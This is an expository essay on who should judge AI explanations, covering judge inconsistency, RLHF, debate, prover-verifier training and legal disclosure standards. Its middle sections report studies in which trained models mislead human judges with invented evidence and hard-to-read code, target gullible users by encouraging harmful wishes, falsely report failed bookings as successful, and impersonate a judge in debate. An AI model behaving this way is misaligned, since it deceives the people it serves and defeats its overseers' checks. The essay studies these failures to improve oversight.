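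The study shows that a developer can't assume a judge would give the same verdict on a second reading. Age, politics, personality and similar traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a recruiter could not have used them to screen out inconsistent judges. Asking judges to rate a few items twice would reveal inconsistency, but it would not reveal that a judge is using a different standard. A judge who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be consistent while answering a different question from everyone else. Judgments of fact may be more consistent than these ratings of harm and quality. Having people check the same factual explanation twice could test this.

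### Whether there is a single right verdict

If two judges disagree about whether a mark on someone's arm is a melanoma, at least one of them is wrong. Aroyo and Welty claimed that, outside mathematics, truth is "entirely relative" and closely tied to consensus, but their experiments don't support this. The readers in those experiments disagreed about what a sentence expressed, and their votes couldn't change whether antibiotics treat typhus.

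Conflicting verdicts on accuracy can both be right when the question is ambiguous. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and in 1963 it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A judge could defend either date. But an explanation that included both dates and what happened on each would be accurate for everyone, so the disagreement shows how to improve the answer.

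Chua and colleagues also had 20 Malaysians say which of three AI responses to each of 107 prompts were acceptable, with three people judging each prompt. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses won a majority. This is weak evidence that a prompt can have several right answers, because the participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. Accepting responses at random at that rate would have produced the same result for about 80% of the prompts. The prompts were also about values, and two acceptable responses need not contradict each other.

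Judges can also differ over how much error an "accurate" explanation may contain. The developer can avoid most of this disagreement by asking about one claim at a time, such as whether the mark has dots near its edge, whether it has a patch with no pattern, or whether it is a melanoma. Competent dermatologists may still disagree about the patch, because "a patch with no pattern" has no sharp boundary as a term.

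The claim that there is no single right verdict is much stronger when judges rate whether an explanation is understandable. A dermatologist who followed the explanation and a patient who didn't can both answer "Did you understand this?" correctly. But "Would at least 85% of adult patients understand this?" has one right answer, which a test of patients could estimate, so if the dermatologist says yes and the patient says no, one of them is wrong.

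People do not always agree more about accuracy than about clarity. The psychiatrists agreed slightly less about correctness than about active listening, though the difference could be chance. Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, asked 38 mathematicians to compare several proofs of the same proposition, and the mathematicians agreed extremely closely about which explained it better. Inglis and Aberdein asked 112 mathematicians to rate a single proof on 20 adjectives, and the mathematicians disagreed widely about its precision and usefulness as well as its beauty. One likely reason for the different results is that comparing proofs avoids differences in how people use a rating scale.

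How much judges agree is a poor guide to whether a question has a right answer. This matters most when an AI has information that its judges cannot check. If half of them believe the diamond is still in the vault and half don't, recording the split as label variation would be a mistake, because the diamond is either there or it isn't. This holds even if the judges have thoughtful reasons and their verdicts stay the same for months.

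## What happens when an AI is trained to satisfy its judges

If a family doctor accepts one false explanation of a melanoma and developers train the AI on the doctor's verdicts, that mistake can affect every explanation the AI writes afterwards, because training teaches the AI to produce more of whatever the doctor accepted.

### How training finds a judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5% of false explanations. In a one-off check, this judge catches a false explanation 19 times out of 20. But an AI in training makes many attempts. If 20 of them are false, the chance that the judge accepts at least one is:

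1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

A better judge mostly delays the problem. A judge who wrongly accepts only 2.5% of false explanations has a 40% chance of accepting at least one after seeing 20 of them, and a 64% chance after 40.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, so knowing the judge's verdict on one wouldn't help predict its verdict on the next. If all 20 were rewordings of a single explanation, the judge might accept all of them or none, and the chance that it accepts at least one would stay close to 5%. Training breaks the assumption in a more worrying way, because once the judge accepts a false explanation, the AI writes more like it, and the judge's error rate on new explanations can climb far above 5%.

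Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze how far this can go. In an idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), where *r* is the response's reward and *β* is how strongly training favors high rewards, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If all overconfident explanations have one score and all careful ones have another, then:

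odds of overconfidence after = odds before × e^(β × (r_overconfident − r_careful))

Suppose 10% of an AI's explanations are overconfident before training. The table shows the percentage afterwards, depending on how often judges prefer an overconfident explanation to a careful one.

| Strength of training (β) | Judges prefer overconfidence 70% of the time | Judges prefer overconfidence 30% of the time |
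|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 21% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 59% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 88% | 0.2% |

Strong training turns a moderate preference in the judges into nearly uniform behavior in the AI. This is useful if the judges lean towards careful explanations and harmful if they don't.

Judges that prefer accurate answers on most questions can still prefer inaccurate ones on the rest. Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. They added a user's wrong suggestion to factual questions and, for each one, generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models then scored the answers. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score.

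The researchers then had another model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the model wrote more answers, the chosen answer agreed with the user's mistake more often on the questions where agreement scored higher, and less often on the others. A developer who looked only at the average over all questions could miss that training was making the answers to a third of them worse.

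### Judges who approved more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models, now long outdated, on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 judges, who were experienced in reading and answering questions, could consult the passage but had only three minutes. In the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program worked.

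For the reading task, the researchers tried two rewards, one based on people's verdicts on arguments about similar questions and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programming task, they based the reward on how the students had checked programs in a pilot. The students had used an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests on a much longer list.

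| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar questions | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the judges were not simply facing harder questions. A judge who flipped a coin would accept half of the wrong answers, but judges on the reading task accepted more than half after the model was trained.

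Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. Afterwards they were more consistent, and they cited invented or cherry-picked evidence that judges found convincing. Wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. The programs also had more tangled logic and were harder to read, so students relied on their tests instead of working out what the code did, and they probably understood less even though approval rose.

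The students spent slightly longer on each program after the model was trained (558 seconds on average, up from 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the result. RLHF doesn't always have this effect. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being right, it gave more correct answers, and its wrong ones misled people far less often. But they did not vary the time limits or the judges' skill. Three minutes is too short to read the whole passage, and judges with an hour might have caught the invented evidence.

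### When an AI can tell its judges apart

Wen and colleagues' judges were paid to find the right answer. Developers can also train an AI on ratings from its own users, who are then both its audience and its judges. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using a language model to simulate users who gave each response a thumbs up or thumbs down.

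In one setting, users told a chatbot about problems such as a temptation to use drugs. The researchers made 2% of the users gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and these users approved when it encouraged a harmful wish. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from what the conversation revealed about them, and it encouraged their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between the trained chatbot and the original model.

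Average approval can hide this kind of harm. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, of whom 20 are susceptible. Before training, 784 of the other 980 approve of its answers, and so do 10 of the 20, so overall approval is 79.4%. After training, the other users get the same answers, but 19 of the 20 susceptible users now approve because the chatbot tells them what they want to hear. Overall approval rises to 80.3%.

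Reporting approval separately for each group wouldn't help either, because the susceptible users would seem to have benefited most. Someone has to read the conversations or find out what happened to the users. But a reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

Williams and colleagues also tried having another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in one setting it led to a subtler problem. A booking assistant had learned to tell users a failed booking had succeeded. With the filter in place, it stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of booking.

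No real users took part, so the study cannot show how common such behavior is. The researchers think paid judges are harder to target, because the AI usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer and can exploit only weaknesses that many judges share. This protection disappears if the judges chat with the AI themselves. Shapira and colleagues suggest another reason to have different people write the questions and judge the answers. People who do both may reward agreement with their own mistakes. A separate judge is less likely to share a particular mistake, though nobody has yet tested whether training with separate judges makes an AI less sycophantic.

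### Changing the presentation of a debate

Debate should make a judge harder to exploit, because an opponent can point out what the judge missed. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way one side presents its case can still change the verdict. They had AI systems write debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers altered one side's speeches in one of four ways, such as making them longer or more technical. Each of 369 people read one debate and said who they thought was the culprit.

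The changes shifted verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would otherwise have won half the verdicts would win about 59%, whether or not it was accusing the right person. The estimates for the four kinds of change ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. None was statistically significant by itself, so the study doesn't show which kinds work.

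The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, which could fairly have persuaded some people, so not all the changes were purely presentation. The researchers had also kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the altered side and none the other way, so the result doesn't apply to just any change of style. But training also keeps whatever works on a judge, so this selection makes the experiment more like training. The result also suggests that some of what sways AI judges sways people too.

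Only 30% of participants correctly identified the altered side. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the change may have made them less likely to choose that side, but participants were asked about it after giving their verdict, and people who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

People were also right more often when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63%, compared with 41%). This gap is larger than the effect of the alterations but harder to interpret, because the speaking order was fixed for each story and the two stories in which that side spoke first may have been easier.

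The debaters changed their style because the researchers told them to, and only one side did so in any debate. In training, both sides could learn the same tricks. The effects might then cancel out, or favor the side with weaker evidence, which has more to gain from distracting the judge.

### Training an AI to be checkable

Developers can also reward an AI for answers that a judge can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this on grade-school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. When they rewarded a model only for right answers, its solutions grew long and eventually became almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

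The researchers then trained the model, which they called the prover, together with a much smaller verifier. In each round, the verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then earned rewards for convincing the verifier, using correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The researchers added the sneaky solutions to the verifier's training for the next round, so it learned from the mistakes that had fooled it.

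As the rounds went on, the prover needed more training to fool the verifier. People given 45 seconds to judge the helpful solutions also became faster and more accurate. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and were correct more often. They were still correct less often than solutions from the model trained only for right answers, a gap the researchers call a "legibility tax".

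The small verifier stood in for a person in a hurry, which was reasonable for these problems because people who judge grade-school mathematics already know the mathematics and mainly lack time. But a patient reading about a melanoma lacks knowledge that even a small language model may have picked up from medical texts. An explanation that the model can check might still leave out a fact the patient needs, such as that harmless moles have an even pattern.

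The method also depended on the researchers knowing the correct answer to every problem, because they used those answers to train both the verifier and the prover. When they rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, people's accuracy did not change significantly from round to round, although that comparison came from a pilot study with design flaws.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. The paper reports solutions that are easier to follow with no loss of accuracy, but it leaves tests on people to future work. A rewritten solution may also be accurate but not faithful, because it can be valid and easy to check without describing how the first model reached its answer.

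### Debate with a weaker judge

When there is no answer key, debate may help a judge avoid rewarding wrong answers. When Kenton and colleagues trained models with a weaker AI judge, the model trained without a critic soon learned to manipulate the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments written as if by someone else in the exchange, such as the judge. Showing the judge two solutions at once, as standard RLHF does, only made the model exploit the judge sooner.

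With a critic, the model's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the other two results. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak. Without an answer key, a developer cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The judge was a smaller model from the same family and could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. It stood in for an older AI supervising its successor and, more loosely, for a person supervising a more capable AI. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the model being trained exploited it sooner. Letting that model answer the critic made up for much of the judge's weakness.

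Training did not turn the debates into good explanations. The critic learned to quibble over the wording of problems, and with the weakened judge it invented quotations. Some versions of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it argued against them anyway because training rewarded it for making the judge reject them. The model still learned to solve more problems, because the judge only had to decide whether the final answer was right. The experiment therefore supports debate as a way to train for correct answers, but it provides little evidence about whether people would find the arguments accurate or understandable.

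*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps a judge, without training any models. The experiments used five pairs of a stronger and a weaker AI on programming problems and logic puzzles. The stronger AI proposed an answer, another copy of that AI acted as the critic by agreeing or disagreeing with the answer, and the weaker AI gave the verdict. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, compared with hearing only the proposer, and made no significant difference in the other two.

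In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge. After the critic gave its opinion, the judge also did less checking of its own and treated that opinion as evidence, much as novices do with a fluent explanation. With only five pairs, this pattern could be a coincidence.

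Most of the benefit came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers. In the successful pairs, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. This matters because training makes wrongly accepted answers more common. One of these judges could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles alone, while its stronger partner solved 62.5%. The weaker judge represented someone who can rarely find an answer but can check a specific objection to one. A family doctor is in a similar position when looking where a critic points to see whether the dots cover the whole mark.

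Some judges may do better if the AI systems cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight (2026)* compared debate with a procedure in which two AI advisers resolve their disagreements step by step. The weakest AI judge did 6.3% better with this procedure than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The comparison covered only one pair of advisers. A weak judge may also be unable to tell when the advisers have agreed on a mistake.

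Carro and colleagues tested people, which none of these three studies of weaker judges did, and their results suggest that a weaker AI can be a poor substitute for a person. People's accuracy rose to 57.6% after debate. Three small AI models given debates from the same collection all became less accurate, though only Gemma 3 4B's drop, from 72.3% to 47.5%, was significant.

The small model began with more right answers than the people did and finished with fewer. The starting scores are not directly comparable, because the researchers had arranged for about half of the people to begin with a false belief about the technology. The model knew more but handled arguments less well, so a developer who chose it to stand in for people because of its knowledge would have been testing that knowledge instead of its ability to handle an argument.

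## Choosing the judges

A developer could ask its own staff, dermatologists, patients, a random sample of the public or another AI to judge the melanoma explanation. The right choice depends on what the verdicts are for. Coyne distinguishes three roles for judges in RLHF. Judges may extend the designers' judgment by deciding cases as the designers would if they had time. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold authority, so that their verdict counts because of who they are. A random sample of the people the AI will serve could have this role. Judges with authority can settle a question without claiming to have found the correct answer.

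The table applies Coyne's advice to the melanoma explanation.

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who tend to judge as the designers do | Would the company approve of this wording? | Compare them with the designers' own verdicts |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Does the mark have a patch with no pattern? | See whether the judges agree |
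| Evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or people who know the community well | Would most patients find this wording frightening? | Don't expect agreement, because the community may be divided |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the AI give patients this news before a doctor does? | Don't expect agreement, either among the judges or with the designers |

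A judge's role matters most when the judge and the designer disagree. The designer can overrule a judge whose job is to extend the designer's views. A judge who supplies evidence gives the designer a reason to reconsider, while one with authority gives the designer a reason to comply even if the designer still thinks the judge is wrong.

Since judges can share a mistake, a pathologist's report, where there is one, is a better check on a fact than agreement.

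### How mixed roles defeat a scheme

Coyne finds conflicting roles in well-known training methods. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, to their own preferences. They screened applicants for the judging work partly by how often the applicants agreed with them, with a soft cutoff of 75%. But they also asked applicants how well they could recognize speech that was sensitive for different groups, which is a qualification for supplying evidence. An applicant who knew a group well, and therefore disagreed with the researchers about what offended it, would have done worse on the agreement test, a kind of conflict Coyne calls self-defeat.

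The same project told judges to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standard. One judge could apply company policy, another a personal view, and a third the community's view. Coyne calls the result fragmentation and suggests that it may partly explain why judges in such projects often agree little.

In 2022, Anthropic's researchers instead let judges interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not remove people for disagreeing. But they also discussed hard cases with the judges in a chat channel, which may have made the judges' opinions less independent. Coyne accepts that the channel may have been necessary to run the project.

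A developer can also misrepresent its judges' role. Suppose 12 of 20 dermatologists accept an explanation, and the developer then drops six of the eight who rejected it because they disagree too often with its staff. It can now announce that 86% of its dermatologists approved, when the true figure was 60%. If the explanation harms someone, the dermatologists will seem responsible for a decision that the developer largely made itself.

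Some mixtures of reasons for accepting a judgment do work. For example, people accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to be right and because courts choose jurors at random. If designers only want their judges to find the truth, they should choose people for their knowledge.

Coyne mainly recommends separating the qualities of an answer and choosing judges for each. Designers can decide most matters of style, the public should have authority over some political questions, and factual accuracy requires evidence. Coyne's example for accuracy is whether an AI has stated the correct dose of a medicine. Designers know no more about this than the people they hire. That is a reason to look for judges outside the company, but a typical paid judge doesn't know the dose either, so the developer needs a pharmacist.

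Coyne does not say who should judge whether an explanation is understandable. But testing patients can establish whether they can follow it, so this question also calls for evidence.

### Seven candidates

| Judge | Faults this judge can detect | Faults this judge tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Designers | Departures from what they asked for, and some mismatches with how the system works | Errors in other fields, and wording that confuses outsiders |
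| Domain experts | False claims and missing evidence in their field | Gaps that experts fill in without noticing |
| Intended audience | Unfamiliar words, missing steps and errors about their own lives | Fluent falsehoods, and omissions they have no reason to suspect |
| Representative public sample | Wording that confuses many people, and conflicts with common values | Problems that affect only a small group |
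| Least informed reader | Any step that depends on background knowledge | Most factual errors, and the loss of details that others need |
| People who bear the consequences | Errors about their own case, and missing information that matters to them | Technical errors |
| AI standing in for a reader | Contradictions and some factual errors, in far more explanations than people could read | Confusion that human readers would feel |

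Designers can test the system itself, for instance by removing the ruler from the photograph, so they are well placed to check whether an explanation is faithful. But they want their product to pass. If they also judge the dermatology, training will teach the AI to repeat whatever they get wrong about skin.

Domain experts are scarce. If a dermatologist needs five minutes to compare two explanations, 50,000 comparisons would take more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Experts can also teach an AI to leave gaps in its explanations without approving anything false. This happens if they keep choosing the shorter of two accurate explanations because they can fill in what it omits.

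The intended audience has the opposite weakness. Patients will mark an explanation down for a gap that confuses them, but they may reward one that fills the gap with an invented detail. Training an AI on their judgments can therefore make its explanations easier to follow but less accurate.

A representative sample of the public is a good way to find out what most people think or understand, but it can miss a rare problem. Coyne distinguishes representative groups, which match the proportions in the population, from diverse ones, which include many kinds of people whatever their numbers. Diversity matters more when judges are looking for possible harms, because people may not foresee how a decision would affect someone in a different position.

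The least informed readers are more useful for setting a minimum, such as the share of them who must answer a question correctly, than for judging the whole explanation. Other judges can assess the rest. An explanation that the least informed reader understands may not suit everyone, because help for beginners can hinder others, as it did the experienced apprentices who learned less from circuit diagrams with added text. There is also always someone who knows less, and an AI trained to satisfy ever less informed readers could end up telling every patient only "This may be cancer."

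An AI may explain a decision to someone other than the person it affects. A bank's AI, for example, may explain a refused loan to the loan officer rather than the applicant. The applicant might notice at once that the AI used an old address, and has a strong reason to look for such mistakes. But wanting the loan can also bias applicants' judgment. They may reject even an accurate explanation of a refusal, and may never read the explanation at all if they get the loan.

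### An AI standing in for a reader

An AI can process thousands of explanations in the time a person takes to read a few, so researchers increasingly use AIs in place of human readers. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, the language model GPT-5-mini makes the predictions in some of the tests. But an AI may do well on such a test because of information it already had.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had four language models predict how another program would classify texts. In one task, the models predicted whether the program would label the subject of a short biography a dentist, a physician or a surgeon. The program had classified half of the test texts correctly and half wrongly, so a language model that always gave the true label would score 50%.

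Given a description of the task but no explanations or examples, the stand-ins scored above 70% on several sets of texts. To score 70%, a stand-in had to reproduce at least 40% of the program's mistakes, since 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%. Language models probably make mistakes on some of the same texts as the program did. Explanations raised the scores only slightly for three of the four stand-ins, and the fourth showed the opposite pattern.

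The content of the explanations also seemed to matter little. One kind showed words that counted against the label "dentist", such as "scholarship" and "professor". Another showed words that counted in favor of it, such as "dentistry" and "teeth", which seems far more useful. On the biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, both kinds led to the same average score of 0.712.

Researchers can replace the labels with meaningless ones, such as "Class 0", so that a stand-in cannot just solve the task itself. Poché and colleagues found that, with these labels, the best-scoring explanations revealed only which real label each meaningless one stood for, and nothing about how the program worked.

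These results don't prove that the stand-ins ignored the explanations. The clearest gains came on a harder task, telling apart emotions such as anger and annoyance. Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the program's mistakes in the test, so that knowing the true answer helps less.

Researchers can make a language model a more realistic stand-in for a person by fitting it to real readers. In *KnowledgeGain*, Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) had 30 science and engineering undergraduates answer questions about 30 research topics before and after reading about them. Every question included the option "I do not know". A language model that simply answered the same questions was much too accurate and never chose that option. Telling it to act like a particular kind of reader made little difference.

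The researchers got better results by making the model answer from a short memory of the text and give a probability for each option, including "I do not know". They also adjusted it to match how often the students had been right, wrong or unsure. It still gave correct answers too much probability before reading, and gave "I do not know" too much after reading social media posts. But new human readers learned more from news articles selected with the model than from ones produced by a strong existing method. A model fitted to undergraduates would need refitting before it could stand in for patients who read poorly.

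An AI can also stand in for experts. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose between pairs of AI answers in their fields. An AI judge made the same overall choice as the dietitians 68% of the time and as the psychologists 64% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Current models may do better. The experts might not agree with one another much more often, which may explain some of the AI judge's disagreement with them.

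### The argument for experts only

The case for letting only experts judge accuracy is simple:

1. Only someone who can detect an explanation's errors can vouch for its accuracy.
2. Only experts can detect its errors.
3. So only experts can vouch for its accuracy.

The first premise is true only if "detect" includes using a reliable test. A hospital clerk who could not recognize a melanoma can confirm the diagnosis from the pathologist's report. Likewise, people who had not followed the Riemann proof could certify it once computers had checked every step. In both cases, experts had put their knowledge into the test, so the person relying on it didn't need that knowledge. Being able to detect an error is also not enough, because an expert cannot vouch for a page they only skimmed.

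The second premise is false for some errors. If the explanation adds that the mark has doubled in size since last summer, a dermatologist seeing it for the first time cannot tell whether that is true, but the patient may know that it has looked the same for 20 years. The premise is more plausible for claims that take training to check, such as what a patch with no pattern suggests. When the AI was wrong about claims like these, it badly misled the laypeople in Xu and colleagues' dermatology study.

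The argument supports a narrower rule, that experts should judge the claims that take expertise to check, either directly or through tests they design. It leaves open who should judge the other claims or the explanation's clarity.

### The argument for the audience

A similar argument favors the people who will read the explanation:

1. An explanation is meant to inform its audience.
2. Only the audience can tell whether it has been informed.
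3. So the audience should judge the explanation.

The first premise is reasonable for an explanation that a patient will act on, but less so for one that a hospital files as a record. The second is true only if being informed means feeling informed. The layperson who thought a "significant" result meant a large one would have called the sentence about the headache pill informative, despite misunderstanding it.

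Patients' answers to questions are good evidence even when their opinion of the explanation isn't, so a developer can test patients without letting them decide whether the explanation passes.

Patients might also claim the right to decide which facts an explanation should include, and courts have had to rule on that claim.

### What the law requires

*Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (UK Supreme Court, 2015) concerned a pregnant woman with diabetes whose doctor did not tell her about a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The doctor routinely withheld this information because patients who knew about the risk would ask for a caesarean section, which the doctor thought was usually against their interests. The baby got stuck and suffered severe injuries.

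Under the older legal test, from the 1957 case *Bolam*, a doctor was not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supported what the doctor had done. In effect, doctors decided what other doctors had to tell patients. The Scottish courts had applied this test, with some qualifications, and found for the health board.

The UK Supreme Court rejected that test for the disclosure of risks. Doctors must now take reasonable care to make sure patients know about any material risk of a recommended treatment, and about reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor should realize that this particular patient would. The second part of this definition came from an Australian case about an operation that could blind a patient in one eye. She was already blind in the other, so the risk mattered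 far more to her than to most people.

The court left medical experts to judge how likely an injury is, but not whether the patient should be told about it, because that depends on the patient's right to choose. The court also observed that doctors who agree on the science may still disagree about mentioning a risk because they differ in how much they respect patients.

The court also refused to make doctors' duty to disclose risks depend on whether patients ask questions, since the people who know least about the risks are the least able to ask. An overseer should therefore not assume an AI explanation is complete because a reader asks no questions. The court added that a doctor does not fulfill the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by routinely getting a signature on a consent form. A patient's click on "clear and accurate" is similarly weak evidence that the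 patient understood an AI explanation.

The UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) limited the patient's role in this division. In the court's example, a diagnosis has ten possible treatments, and the doctor may decide that only four are reasonable if a responsible body of medical opinion agrees. The doctor must then describe those four, with their advantages and material risks, but need not mention the other six. This spares the patient a lot of useless information, but a patient who would have wanted one of the six may never learn that it existed.

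The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions that affect them, in a concise form that is easy to understand. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, involved a woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit too low. But the information Dun & Bradstreet then gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

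An Austrian court appointed an expert to say what the company had to disclose. The expert's list included the mathematical formula and the value given to each fact about her. It also included a year's worth of other scores from the same formula, so that she could check hers.

The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed, finding that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. A company must still explain its decision, however complicated the calculation. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person affected how far different personal data would have changed the result.

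The expert had asked what someone would need to verify the score, which a formula helps with. The judges asked what the customer would need to understand and contest it, and a sentence on how different data would have changed the score helps her do that. The judges also required a company to describe the procedure it actually applied, so an unfaithful explanation fails however clear it is. But the customer usually cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful. When a company says that the details are a trade secret, it must give them to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. A regulator could also check the explanation against those details, though the judges did not give it that task here.

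Neither standard guarantees that readers understand the explanation. People in Xuan and colleagues' study often drew the wrong conclusions from short texts much like the explanation the judges suggested. A judge could find such an explanation intelligible without knowing how many customers would misread it.

### A separate explanation for each audience

A developer could avoid choosing one audience by having the AI write a version for each. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, distinguish three audiences for a financial AI's explanations: finance professionals, regulators and the public. A bank employee may need reasons to put in a file or repeat to a regulator, without needing to know how a neural network works. Some banks are experimenting with language models that turn technical scores into ordinary sentences for staff. Evite and colleagues warn that these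 sentences may be plausible but unfaithful.

*Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that explains the same plan differently to technical experts, to finance and administrative staff, and to people with no relevant expertise. One plan assigns jobs on a building site to robots and a human worker. According to the paper, one robot succeeds at the plumbing on 95% of attempts, can retry twice and costs 5 units, while the worker succeeds on 98%, can retry once and costs 10.

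Suppose the AI gives the plumbing to the robot and writes these explanations:

| Reader | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Robotics engineer | The robot succeeds on 95% of attempts, compared with 98% for the worker, but it is cheaper. |
| Finance manager | The robot costs half as much as the worker. |
| Site worker | The robot is more likely to finish the plumbing. |

If the attempts are independent, the robot finishes with probability 1 − 0.05³, or 99.99%, and the worker with probability 1 − 0.02², or 99.96%. All three explanations are therefore true. But the engineer may think the company is accepting a greater risk of failure to save money, while the site worker believes the opposite.

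A developer can find such conflicts by asking readers of every version the same question, such as "Who is more likely to finish the plumbing?" Comparing the wording would be less reliable, since *Who Does What?* (2026) reports that language models can explain opposite predictions in similar words.

Different versions of an explanation may agree but all be wrong in the same way, so an expert should also check one full account. Each shorter version would then have to follow from that account and include whatever could change its reader's decision. This is much less work than having experts judge every version from scratch.

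Separate versions also give an AI more opportunities to please people. Vázquez and colleagues' system chooses the tone, format and level of detail it expects each kind of user to accept and find effective. If developers rewarded acceptance alone, the AI could learn a different weakness in each audience, like the chatbot that picked out its susceptible users. This would be easier to catch if everyone could read all the versions, since an engineer could see what the AI had told the finance manager.

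### Splitting the task

A developer can also split the judging between the audience and experts, so that each group does only the part it can do. Members of the audience read the explanation and say what they now believe, and experts decide whether those beliefs are true. Dermatologists, for example, would check what patients took from an explanation instead of guessing what they would understand. Drug companies' label comprehension studies work in much the same way.

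Soós and colleagues provide a way to score the results, using readers' answers before and after reading:

knowledge gain = share right after reading − share right before reading

This score can hide false beliefs. Here are invented results for 100 patients who were asked, "Does a patch with no pattern prove that a mark is cancer?"

| | Right | Wrong | "I do not know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 20 | 10 | 70 |
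| After explanation A | 60 | 35 | 5 |
| After explanation B | 60 | 10 | 30 |

Both explanations have a gain of 40 percentage points, but explanation A left 25 more people with a false belief than before, while explanation B left some people unsure and did not increase the number with a false belief. Soós and colleagues count "I do not know" as wrong when they calculate the gain, but they also record it separately. A developer would need to do the same to see the difference between the two explanations.

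To find misunderstandings that nobody foresaw, a developer could ask patients to write down what they understood from the explanation and have experts mark each statement true or false. This takes more of the experts' time, but they would only need to do it for a sample of explanations.

The answer key matters as much as the readers. Soós and colleagues based their questions on the summaries of research papers. If a summary were wrong, readers who learned its mistake would be counted as having gained knowledge. The key for an AI's explanation has to come from somewhere other than the explanation, such as a biopsy to check the diagnosis or a test of the system to check its reasons.

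Whoever writes the questions decides what counts as important. A dermatologist might ask about the patch, while a patient may care more about how soon to see a doctor. *Montgomery* suggests letting patients, or others who would bear the consequences, choose some of the questions. Experts would supply the answers, and a different group of patients would take the test.

### When no human is expert enough

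All these arrangements need someone who knows the right answer. If an AI proposes a new cancer drug and explains it with biology that no researcher has worked out, the designers have no view of their own for judges to extend, and no expert can give reliable evidence about the explanation as a whole.

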